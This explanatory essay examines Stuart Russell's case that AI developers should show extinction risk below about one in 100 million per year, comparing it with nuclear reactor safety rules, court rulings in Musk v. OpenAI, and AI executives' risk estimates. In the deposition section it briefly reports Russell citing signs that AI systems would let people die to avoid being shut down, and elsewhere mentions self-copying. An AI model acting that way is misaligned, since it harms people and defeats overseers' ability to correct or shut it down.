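# Stuart Russell's argument that AI should meet nuclear-reactor safety standards

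## What has Stuart Russell said about AI and nuclear safety standards?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the best-known textbook in the field. He also directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as Senator Richard Blumenthal said in the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing published as *Oversight of A.I* (2024). His recent research concerns how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves, which he calls the problem of control. Since 2023 Russell has argued in the US Senate, in public talks and in a federal lawsuit that governments should treat AI developers much as they treat the builders of nuclear power stations. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to show that the chance of its causing human extinction is extremely small. By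 December 2025 Russell had specified a limit of about one in 100 million per year.

Russell defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant dimension. Extinction risk here means the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. It is narrower than "catastrophe", which also covers disasters most people would survive. An annual probability is the chance that something happens in any one year, and a cumulative probability is the chance that it happens at least once over a longer period. For example, a risk of 1% per year comes to nearly 10% over ten years.

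Russell wants the burden of proof to fall on the developer, so that a product stays off the market until its developer shows that it is safe. If the burden fell on the regulator instead, the product would stay on sale until the regulator showed that it was dangerous.

### The argument in premises

Assembled from Russell's statements between 2023 and 2026, the argument runs as follows.

1. Society limits the annual probability of a meltdown at a nuclear power station.
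2. Human extinction would be far worse than a meltdown, so the limit for extinction must be lower.
3. The heads of AI companies themselves give estimates of the risk that are far above any such limit.
4. Developers must therefore show that the risk is low before they release a system.

If the first three steps hold, the risk is too high. The fourth step is about procedure, and it depends on an additional principle that whoever wants to run something dangerous must supply the evidence. Russell models both the figure of one in 100 million and the procedure on nuclear regulation, but a reader can accept one without the other. For example, a reader might find the figure arbitrary and still think that developers should prove their case, or accept the figure but want a government laboratory to do the measuring.

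The third premise can also be weakened to the claim that nobody has offered evidence that the risk is below the limit. This form is harder to attack because it holds even if the company leaders' estimates are only guesses, and it is enough to hold up a release if developers carry the burden of proof. Russell has used both forms. The procedural part came well before the numbers in his Senate statements, which matters because critics tend to attack the numbers.

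### 2023 and 2024: the comparison before the number

Russell testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023, alongside Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In his written testimony (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*), he responded to the complaint that nobody can regulate AI. He listed nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as things that governments already regulate reasonably well. In each case, the provider has to show that the product meets stated safety criteria before selling it, and Russell wrote, "If that's not possible, so be it."

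He then conceded that AI was not ready for such a process. Nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit all the systems that threaten human existence and no others. There was also no AI equivalent of a standard reactor design, which regulators can approve as a template and whose safety properties engineers understand. Developers could improve a system's behaviour after building it, for example by training it on people's ratings of its answers, but Russell wrote that, in nuclear terms, these methods "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

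In the same testimony, Russell also used nuclear history to argue that an expert's confidence that a technology is far off is a poor reason to delay preparing for it. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk and conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell thought that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce AGI by themselves and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing, so he was not predicting its imminent arrival. His case for regulation does not depend on a short timeline or on his technical forecasts being right.

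In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December 2023, Russell (2023) reduced his earlier proposal to one principle: developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously" to a regulator that a system is safe before releasing it. He wrote that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way. He admitted that "safe" was too vague to be a legal requirement, so he proposed that developers at least prove their systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves. He also cited nuclear safety as evidence that rival states can agree on rules, since every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control.

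The December statement sets no limit on the probability of extinction. Both 2023 documents use stricter language than a limit would. Russell wrote of the need to ensure "with absolute certainty" that AGI systems remain safe. No reactor meets that standard, and no regulator could apply it. A limit of one in 100 million per year is a concession by comparison, because it allows some risk. The dispute is then about how much risk to allow, which engineers in other industries know how to argue about.

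In late July 2024, Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, interviewed Russell before an audience in Paris and published the transcript as *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (2024). Russell compared AI companies to someone who wants to build a nuclear power station by collecting a lot of enriched uranium and making a big pile of it. When asked how they will stop the pile from exploding and killing everyone within 100 miles, they say they have no idea. "That's the situation that we're in," Russell said. He said companies planned to spend roughly $400 billion in two years on creating AGI without knowing what would happen if they succeeded, and that they should stop until they could explain how they would control the result.

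The uranium image works because nobody would ask the neighbours to prove that the pile is dangerous. But everyone agrees that enough uranium in one place can kill people, and physicists can calculate when, whereas the danger from AI is disputed. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction will say that a builder's ignorance is not evidence of a hazard. Russell's medical examples, from the same talk, answer this objection better. The US Food and Drug Administration does not have to show that a new drug kills people. The maker has to show that it does not, and cannot get a licence by arguing that the proof is too difficult or too expensive. This rule applies to all new drugs, although most are not as dangerous as a pile of uranium.

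Russell also explained why he wants approval before release rather than lawsuits afterwards. A few days earlier, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had disabled Windows computers around the world. He guessed the losses at $100 billion, give or take a factor of ten, and noted that the company's contract limited its liability to a refund. Even if a court set the contract aside, the company could not pay such a sum, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent. The argument is stronger for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

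Russell was also asked in Paris whether it could be dangerous to test AI systems by trying to provoke bad behaviour. He brought up Chernobyl, where, as he understood it, the accident happened during a safety test with some of the protections switched off. In a comparison with aircraft licensing, he imagined the regulator telling an applicant to come back with "quantitative guarantees of safety", which implies a numerical standard but doesn't specify the number.

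### The figures of December 2025 to February 2026

Russell gave a figure on 2 December 2025 in a deposition, which is sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial. He was Elon Musk's expert witness on AI in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company Musk co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk claimed they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quoted the exchange on extinction at length.

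The questioner asked whether there was any "scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on AGI extinction risk". Russell called that the right question. He offered no method, but said people need confidence that the risk is no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. He could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from, except that they were the best guesses of people who follow the technology. He put the risk that the human race would accept as reasonable at "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", and said that nothing the chief executives and other experts were saying gave any reason to believe the actual risk was near that. When asked again, Russell said that a percentage was very difficult to give, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He described the evidence so far as qualitative and mentioned signs that AI systems would let people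 die to avoid being switched off.

This amounts to a "no", and each side can use it. OpenAI's lawyers could say that if no percentage is reliable, then 25% is no better founded than zero. Russell can say that a developer with no reliable percentage cannot show that the risk is below one in 100 million. Both inferences are sound, and which one matters depends on who carries the burden of proof. Without a reliable percentage, a developer who has to prove safety can't bring the system to market, but a regulator who has to prove danger can't stop it.

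That answer used asteroids rather than reactors as the comparison, so the figure of one in 100 million has had more than one justification. Whether either justification supports the figure depends on what nuclear regulators require and on how much worse than a meltdown one considers extinction.

In the deposition as *PC Gamer* quotes it, Russell credits a 25% estimate to Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Russell or the stenographer may have confused Acemoglu with Dario Amodei, whose name sounds similar and who gave a 25% figure in 2025, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recalled. But Russell names Amodei a moment later, in a list of people whose numbers are "all in this range", and it would be strange to cite the same man twice in a row. This uncertainty matters little to the argument, which requires only that some heads of AI companies give estimates of about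 that size.

Russell repeated the comparison with figures that month, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* and in a newspaper interview, and again in talks in January and February 2026. The table includes these and the earlier statements. A dash means Russell gave no figure for the comparison.

| Date | Occasion | Meltdown figure | Extinction limit | Estimate quoted for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | Senate testimony | – | – | – |
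| 6 December 2023 | Senate forum statement | – | – | – |
| Late July 2024 | Talk in Paris | – | "quantitative guarantees", no value | – |
| 2 December 2025 | Deposition | – (compares with asteroids) | 1 in 100 million per year | 25%, credited to Acemoglu, with others in the same range |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Interviews and talks | between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per year | about 1 in 100 million per year | 10–25%, credited to heads of AI companies |

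The meltdown figure Russell gives varies tenfold between occasions. His limit for extinction risk, one in 100 million, is 100 times stricter than the regulators' limit if they tolerate one meltdown in a million reactor-years, but only ten times stricter if they tolerate one in ten million. This inconsistency doesn't weaken his broad claim that a 10% or 25% risk is far too high, but it makes it hard to treat one in 100 million as the result of a calculation.

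### *Musk v. OpenAI*: the motion, the ruling and the testimony

OpenAI asked the court to bar Russell from testifying. Its motion called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a civil society group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and been subpoenaed by the company, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The motion was awkward public relations, but it was less contradictory legally than it looks, because a company can think a risk deserves priority and still object to a witness giving a jury percentage estimates of it.

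At a hearing on 13 March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would probably let Russell testify. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least bar testimony that AGI could threaten human existence. According to Local News Matters, he told her that Russell had determined, with no scientific basis, a risk of 1 to 3 percent each year over a ten-year period, and that jurors might start to worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers put no number on the risk and said they cited the industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that it exists.

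Russell most likely arrived at a risk of 1 to 3 percent a year by converting company heads' estimates into annual terms to compare them with an annual limit, and OpenAI's lawyer then presented the result as Russell's own finding. If the annual probability is *p*, the probability of at least one occurrence in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That gives 9.6% for an annual risk of 1% and 26% for 3%, almost exactly the ends of the 10–25% range that Russell attributes to company heads.

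In *Pretrial Order No. 2*, dated 25 March 2026, the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted Musk's confirmation that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own opinion. She allowed three of the four opinions that summarised Russell's evidence: that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, that it presents substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it better, and that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. She found him well qualified to give these opinions and rejected OpenAI's complaint that he had not examined the company's own safety practices.

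She excluded the fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them adequately. Quoting an earlier case, she wrote that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay", meaning other people's statements that the other side has no chance to question. She added that, to the extent the opinion rested on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

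The order does not settle whether the risk is real, but it identifies a weakness in the third premise. The estimates are second-hand, and the people who made them have not explained them to anyone who could cross-examine them. This matters less outside a courtroom, because Russell does not need the estimates to be accurate. A chief executive who puts the risk at 25% has already conceded that the company cannot show it to be one in 100 million.

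Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that he told the judge, "We all could die because of AI." She replied that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible, but that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She said a federal court might hold that trial one day, and that it was ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field. Musk had already testified that AI "could also kill everyone", a claim she excluded from Russell's testimony.

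Russell testified in early May 2026, for $5,000 an hour. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he listed AI harms such as racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users towards psychosis. He also described a "winner take all" struggle in which the first company to develop AGI would have a large and growing lead over the rest. When he turned from individual harms to harms across society, such as large-scale job losses, OpenAI's side objected that he was speculating, according to TechYes' *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026), a copy of a live blog.

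Russell told the jury that pursuing AGI conflicts with pursuing safety. According to AIChief's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, his larger concerns about human existence were not aired in open court. Neither was the comparison between the company leaders' estimates and a limit of one in 100 million. The rest of his testimony was background about the industry. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* observed that Musk's lawyers still had to connect it to particular decisions by OpenAI.

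## What do nuclear regulators require, and does one in 100 million follow?

No US law limits the probability of a meltdown. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls for "adequate protection" of the public and leaves regulators to decide what that means. For two decades they did so without using probabilities, by making pessimistic assumptions about accidents and requiring several layers of protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical goals only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a reactor core in Pennsylvania partly melted. Hossein Nourbakhsh tells this history in NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

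### Goals, benchmarks and a few limits

In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical goals for the risk to people who live near a nuclear plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The 0.1% is a share of the other risks people live with, but it is easy to mistake for the probability of an accident. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) write in *Affirmative safety*, a proposal for regulating AI, that plants must keep the risk of fatalities below 0.1%, and they explain the percentage in a footnote. If each reactor had a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident every year, the world's 440 or so reactors would have one about every two years. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) report in *Safety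 Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* that the US goals generally translate into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer.

Neither goal mentions meltdowns. The measure closest to Russell's "meltdown" is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the nuclear fuel. A 1983 draft of the NRC's policy included a figure of one in 10,000, but the commissioners dropped it from the final version. In 1990 they brought it back as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" but told their staff not to impose it as a requirement, because the calculations were too uncertain. NRC staff have since described the whole policy statement as "not a regulation".

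Core damage harms the public only if radioactive material escapes from the containment building, so regulators set separate figures for large releases. The NRC's 1986 guideline was one in a million per reactor-year. Its staff spent years trying to define "large" but stopped in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals. The staff now uses a figure of one in 100,000 for a large early release, one that happens before people nearby can evacuate.

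The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety guides for governments. Its 2024 guide to calculating the risk of core damage cites objectives of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants and one in 100,000 for future ones. It notes that some countries treat such numbers as aims and others as strict limits. For large radioactive releases, the IAEA (2025) calls for "practical elimination", which means a designer has to show that the sequence of events leading to the release is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

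The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets two figures for the annual risk that an accident at a nuclear site eventually kills 100 or more people. ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) tells inspectors that a new site should at least meet one in 100,000, and that one in ten million reflects modern standards. The legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and neither figure is a legal limit. A 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* keeps both figures but tells inspectors to stop asking for improvements once a site meets the stricter one.

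Some countries have limits, including Switzerland, which puts one in its law. The regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

| Country or body | Event | Annual figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor | Benchmark |
| US | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor | Guideline |
| IAEA | Core damage, existing / future plants | 1 in 10,000 / 1 in 100,000 per reactor | Objective |
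| UK | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 / 1 in 10 million per site | Target |
| Switzerland | Core damage, existing plants | 1 in 10,000 per reactor | Legal limit |
| Netherlands | Core damage | 1 in a million per reactor | Limit |
| India | Large early release, internal causes at full power | 1 in 10 million per reactor | Limit |

### Where Russell's meltdown figures fit

Russell's meltdown figure of one in a million per year is a hundred times stricter than the US benchmark for core damage, and his other figure, one in ten million, is a thousand times stricter. Both are wrong as descriptions of what US regulators require. The first is right for the Netherlands, where Gordon and colleagues show that one in a million is the limit on core damage for both old and new plants.

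Both figures work better as limits on large releases of radioactive material. One in a million is a common limit for these, used for new plants in Canada, China, Hungary, Poland and South Korea. In 1976 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety also proposed one in a million per reactor-year for a "serious accident", which it defined as one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

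Russell's figures are also close to what engineers calculate for newer reactors. Nourbakhsh writes that risk estimates for new designs are lower than those for today's plants by a factor of ten or more. For example, Westinghouse's calculated core damage frequency for its AP1000 is about five in ten million. By 1990 the industry had set a goal of one in 100,000 for future reactors. The NRC applauded the goal but declined to make it a rule. Russell may have confused what regulators demand with what designers say they achieve.

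The mistake doesn't weaken his argument much. If he started from the US benchmark and still made extinction a hundred times less acceptable than a meltdown, his limit would be one in a million. Some company heads put the risk at 10% or more, which would still be far above that limit.

### How engineers calculate a meltdown frequency

Nobody can watch a reactor for a million years, so engineers calculate the risk of an accident using probabilistic risk assessment. They start from the failure rates of components, which they can observe, and work out how failures could combine to cause an accident.

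Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once every ten years. This is the initiating event, with a frequency of 0.1 per year. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel goes on producing heat and someone has to keep it cool. The plant has two emergency cooling systems, and either is enough. Canada and Romania require that a safety system fail less than once in 1,000 demands, so take 0.001 for each. The core overheats only if the grid connection fails and then both systems fail:

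0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million per year.

The engineers repeat this for every other initiating event they can think of, such as burst pipes, fires and earthquakes, and add up the results. A real assessment has a great many of these sequences, but this example shows how three ordinary reliability figures can produce a very small number.

The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a flood, a bad batch of valves, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. Both systems then fail together about once in 10,000 demands instead of once in a million. The frequency of core damage becomes 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in 100,000 per year. That is a hundred times higher, although each system is as reliable as before. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the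 grid connection and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, so the initiating event and the common cause had the same origin.

A second stage of the assessment covers the containment building. For new designs, the NRC accepted a one-in-ten chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged. If core damage occurs once in 100,000 reactor-years, a large release would occur once in a million reactor-years, the figure many countries use.

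The result leaves out whatever the engineers didn't think of. The NRC's advisers warned in 1987 of "inevitable incompleteness in analysis", and the IAEA guide excludes sabotage and other malicious acts. In 1980 the same advisers doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that core melts were much rarer than one in 10,000. That is partly why they wanted a separate limit on releases.

### The accident record

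The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Leaving aside smaller fuel melts at early plants, cores have melted in three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima, where three cores melted. That is about one accident every 7,000 reactor-years and one melted core every 4,000.

Both rates are worse than those calculated in the 1970s. The Rasmussen report, the first full risk assessment of US reactors, estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* notes that even this rate meant a core melt every 40 years in a world fleet of 500 reactors, which was more often than people had assumed.

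Three accidents are too few to establish the accident rate, but they can rule out some rates. If the true frequency had been one in 10,000, we would expect two accidents by now, and the chance of three or more would be about one in three. The record is therefore compatible with the US benchmark. If the true frequency had been one in a million, the chance of three or more would be less than one in 700,000. So past reactors fell far short of Russell's meltdown figure. Newer designs may meet it, but they have not run long enough to show it.

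If each of 440 reactors has a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be a case somewhere about every 23 years on average, and a 93% chance of at least one in 60 years. At one in a million, there would be a case about every 2,300 years, and a 2.6% chance of at least one in 60 years.

Nuclear regulators' figures apply to each reactor, or in the UK to each site. In the statements quoted earlier, Russell does not make clear whether his limit applies to each AI system or to all of them together. If 440 systems each carried an extinction risk of one in 100 million per year, the combined annual risk would be about one in 230,000. Unlike a meltdown, human extinction can happen only once, so a limit on its risk makes most sense as a total for all systems. A regulator would then have to divide that total among developers, and probably among countries.

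### How much worse than a meltdown is extinction?

Russell sets the acceptable chance of extinction lower than that of a meltdown mainly because extinction is worse. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), a newspaper article, he starts from one meltdown in ten million years and says an acceptable chance of extinction has "got to be" between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which is 10 to 100 times lower.

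Counting deaths gives a much larger gap. If a meltdown kills 10,000 people, which is a high figure, and society tolerates a one in a million chance of it per year, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 per year. To keep expected deaths the same when the accident kills all eight billion people, the annual probability must be 0.01 divided by eight billion, or about one in 800 billion. Russell's limit of one in 100 million allows 80 expected deaths per year, 8,000 times as many. A limit 100 times stricter than the one for meltdowns would be proportionate if a typical meltdown killed 80 million people.

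The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent made this kind of argument in a paper he first circulated in 2000. Some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the probability of this was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years, and called the collider safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that the bound still allowed 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. The bound he rejected works out to 2 in a billion per year, which is five times stricter than Russell's limit.

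Kent then worked out a limit from the UK's rules on nuclear waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of an event that would kill about five people. The world's population at the time was about a billion times larger than five, so a consistent limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a million billion. Kent wanted the actual risk to be well below this because people are usually more averse to one large loss than to many small ones.

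Kent also tried counting future people. If the population could stay at ten billion for another billion years, with each person living 100 years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. The limit then falls to 10⁻²² per year. He admitted that this step was controversial, since it is unclear who bears the loss when people are never born.

Dutch nuclear rules imply a limit about as strict without considering the future. For accidents that kill more than ten people off the site, the tolerated frequency is one in 1,000 per year divided by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times rarer. At eight billion deaths, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year, though nobody wrote the rule with extinction in mind.

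The head of a CERN panel on collider safety thought it "absurd" to multiply such tiny probabilities by the world's population. Kent replied that risk analysts do this all the time with smaller losses. A better objection, which he partly accepted, is that the calculation leaves out benefits. A collider may lead to discoveries that save lives, and AI's supporters expect far greater benefits from AI than anyone expected from a collider. If a system prevented thousands of deaths a year, 80 expected deaths would seem acceptable, at least to someone who gives no extra weight to everyone dying at once. This supports a limit looser than one in a trillion, but the limit would then depend on the benefits, which the comparison with meltdowns does not measure.

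### The asteroid comparison

In his deposition, Russell justified one in 100 million by comparison with asteroids and similar hazards, and the number does fit estimates of asteroid risk. Kent cites an estimate of one in 100 million per year for the impact of an asteroid 10 kilometres across, big enough to make human extinction very plausible. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* gives a chance of about one in a million that an impact causes extinction before 2100, which is also close to one in 100 million per year.

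Asteroids are only one natural hazard. Humanity has survived so long that the total risk of extinction from natural hazards cannot be very high. Researchers have used this survival record to estimate that the risk is below one in 14,000 per year, and probably below one in 87,000. These are upper bounds, so the true risk could be far lower.

Kent uses the name "argument of dominant risk" for the underlying idea that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks people already face. The argument is weak in its plain form, because nobody chose the asteroid risk and an AI risk of the same size would double the total. The NRC also compares new risks with existing ones, but it allows a plant to add only 0.1% to them. Applying that rule to the asteroid risk gives a limit of one in 100 billion per year, a thousand times stricter than Russell's. Applying it to the upper bound on all natural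 extinction risk gives one in 87 million, which is close to Russell's number. This is the most direct way to get from a nuclear safety rule to one in 100 million, but Russell does not make this argument in the statements quoted earlier, and the match is partly luck because the true natural risk may be far below the bound.

### One in 100 million as a judgement

| Starting point | Implied limit on extinction per year |
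|---|---|
| 0.1% of the upper bound on natural extinction risk | 1 in 87 million |
| Same as the risk of a 10-kilometre asteroid | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% of the asteroid risk | 1 in 100 billion |
| Same expected deaths as a one-in-a-million accident that kills 10,000 | 1 in 800 billion |
| Same expected deaths as the UK's stricter figure for 100 deaths | 1 in 800 trillion |
| Kent, counting people alive now | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
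| Kent, counting future people | 1 in 10²² |
| Dutch rule for accidents with many deaths | 1 in 6 × 10²² |

These results are too far apart for one in 100 million to be a calculation from nuclear standards. In his deposition, Russell presented it as the level of risk that the human race would accept as reasonable. That combines a claim about public opinion, which pollsters could test, with a moral view that people ought to have a say in the risk. Similarly, when the NRC's advisers drafted the first set of nuclear figures in 1980, they treated the choice of criteria as, in Nourbakhsh's words, a "predominantly social and political task".

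Others who start from nuclear regulation choose different numbers. Wasil and colleagues suggest, purely as an illustration, a limit of one in 100,000 on the chance of a loss of control over AI that could lead to extinction or other catastrophes, but they do not say over what period. Most of the methods in the table give a stricter limit than Russell's, several by a factor of a million or more, so someone who finds his limit arbitrary will have trouble deriving a looser one.

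## What do the 10–25% estimates measure, and how large is the gap?

Russell compares his limit with company heads' estimates of the actual risk. According to PC Gamer, he said in his deposition that the estimates of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were in a range around 25%. Newspaper and podcast versions of the argument add Elon Musk of xAI. But in the interviews that seem to be the source of these figures, only Amodei and Musk gave a percentage, and both were sometimes talking about outcomes other than extinction.

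### What the company heads said

On 17 September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", industry shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave no time frame and did not say that "badly" meant extinction. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between, so he was probably giving a rough split between good and bad outcomes rather than the probability of a defined event.

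The 10% attributed to Pichai is most likely the podcaster Lex Fridman's estimate. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* reports that Pichai "said 10 per cent". In June 2025, Fridman asked him how likely AGI and its successors were to destroy human civilisation, and mentioned that his own figure was about 10%. Pichai gave no figure, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic, because a high risk would lead people to unite against it. He was distinguishing the danger if nobody acts from the danger after people respond, and a single percentage can't express both.

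Musk has given several estimates, for different outcomes. In early 2024 he said there was some chance that AI "will end humanity" and put it at 10 to 20%, without explaining why, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*. In Riyadh that October he gave the same range for the chance "that it goes bad", as Fortune (2024) reported. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in March 2025 about killer robots annihilating humanity, Musk answered "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", within five to ten years, as Reilly quoted him in *The Spectator*. This is the only one of the company heads' answers that both concerns extinction and gives a time period. According to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Musk added that extreme prosperity for everyone was 80% likely, so he too left little room for anything in between.

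Summify's *An AI Expert Warning*, a machine-made summary of Russell's appearance on *The Diary of a CEO*, attributes an estimate of 30% to Musk, higher than any figure above. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk said only that the risk was "not zero". When the interviewer asked whether he still believed in 10 to 20%, he replied that in the long run we're all dead.

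Hassabis declined to give a number. In July 2025 he told Lex Fridman that a p(doom) figure would imply a level of precision "that is not there", and said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Summify lists a remark by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI is the biggest risk to human existence, but no percentage. So unless Russell was drawing on private conversations, he was wrong to place Pichai and Hassabis in a numerical range.

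### Newer estimates, and why the outcome matters

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). His estimate suits Russell's argument better because, although he doesn't run a company, he specified both the outcome and the period, and his job is to prevent that outcome. A month earlier Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said the probability was "not zero" and anything beyond that was "just me guessing". Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, quoted her alongside the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades.

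"Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Even one person's estimate can vary widely depending on which outcome is meant. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future in the same period. Both figures appear in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book about AI extinction. Even the 20% is not an estimate of extinction, because it includes outcomes in which some people survive.

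If Amodei's 25% divides in the same proportion as Christiano's figures, the chance of mass death is about 11%. This roughly halves the estimate, which matters little when the gap is a factor of hundreds of thousands.

### From cumulative to annual probability

The 10–25% estimates are of cumulative risk over decades, while Russell's limit of one in 100 million is per year. Dividing the estimates by the limit gives a gap of 10 to 25 million times, but that treats the whole risk as if it fell in one year.

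To convert, suppose that the annual probability is the same every year. To survive *T* years, humanity has to survive each of them in turn, so the chance of survival is one minus the annual probability, raised to the power *T*. If *P* is the cumulative probability, that chance also equals 1 − *P*. Solving for the annual probability gives:

annual probability = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

A 10% probability over ten years is equivalent to about 1.05% per year, since the tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895. That is roughly a million times Russell's limit. A 25% probability over ten years is about 2.8% per year, or 2.8 million times the limit. A 10% probability over a century is about 0.105% per year, or roughly 100,000 times the limit. Changing the period from ten years to a century therefore affects the result more than changing the estimate from 10% to 25%.

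| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Annual probability | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025: 10–20% | Robots annihilate humanity | 5–10 years | 1.05–4.4% | 1–4.4 million |
| Hubinger, 2026: over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 1.05% | Over 1 million |
| Hinton: 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | 0.35–0.74% | 350,000–740,000 |
| Amodei, 2025: 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 2.8% if 10 years, 0.29% if 100 | 2.8 million or 290,000 |

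The risk from AI is unlikely to be the same every year. It might be tiny until somebody builds AGI and then jump. But uneven risk doesn't help the developers, because the risk must still be at least 1.05% in some year for the ten-year total to reach 10%. If nearly all of the 10% falls in the year someone releases AGI, direct division is correct for that year and the gap is a factor of ten million.

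### "100,000 to a million times too dangerous"

In the newspaper interview of December 2025, Russell said that "our AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". He had just given his limit as one in 100 million to one in a billion per year. An annual risk of 0.1% is 100,000 times the looser limit and a million times the stricter one, which matches his answer exactly. It also comes to about 10% over a century. The simplest explanation is that Russell took the lowest figure credited to company heads and spread it over a long period.

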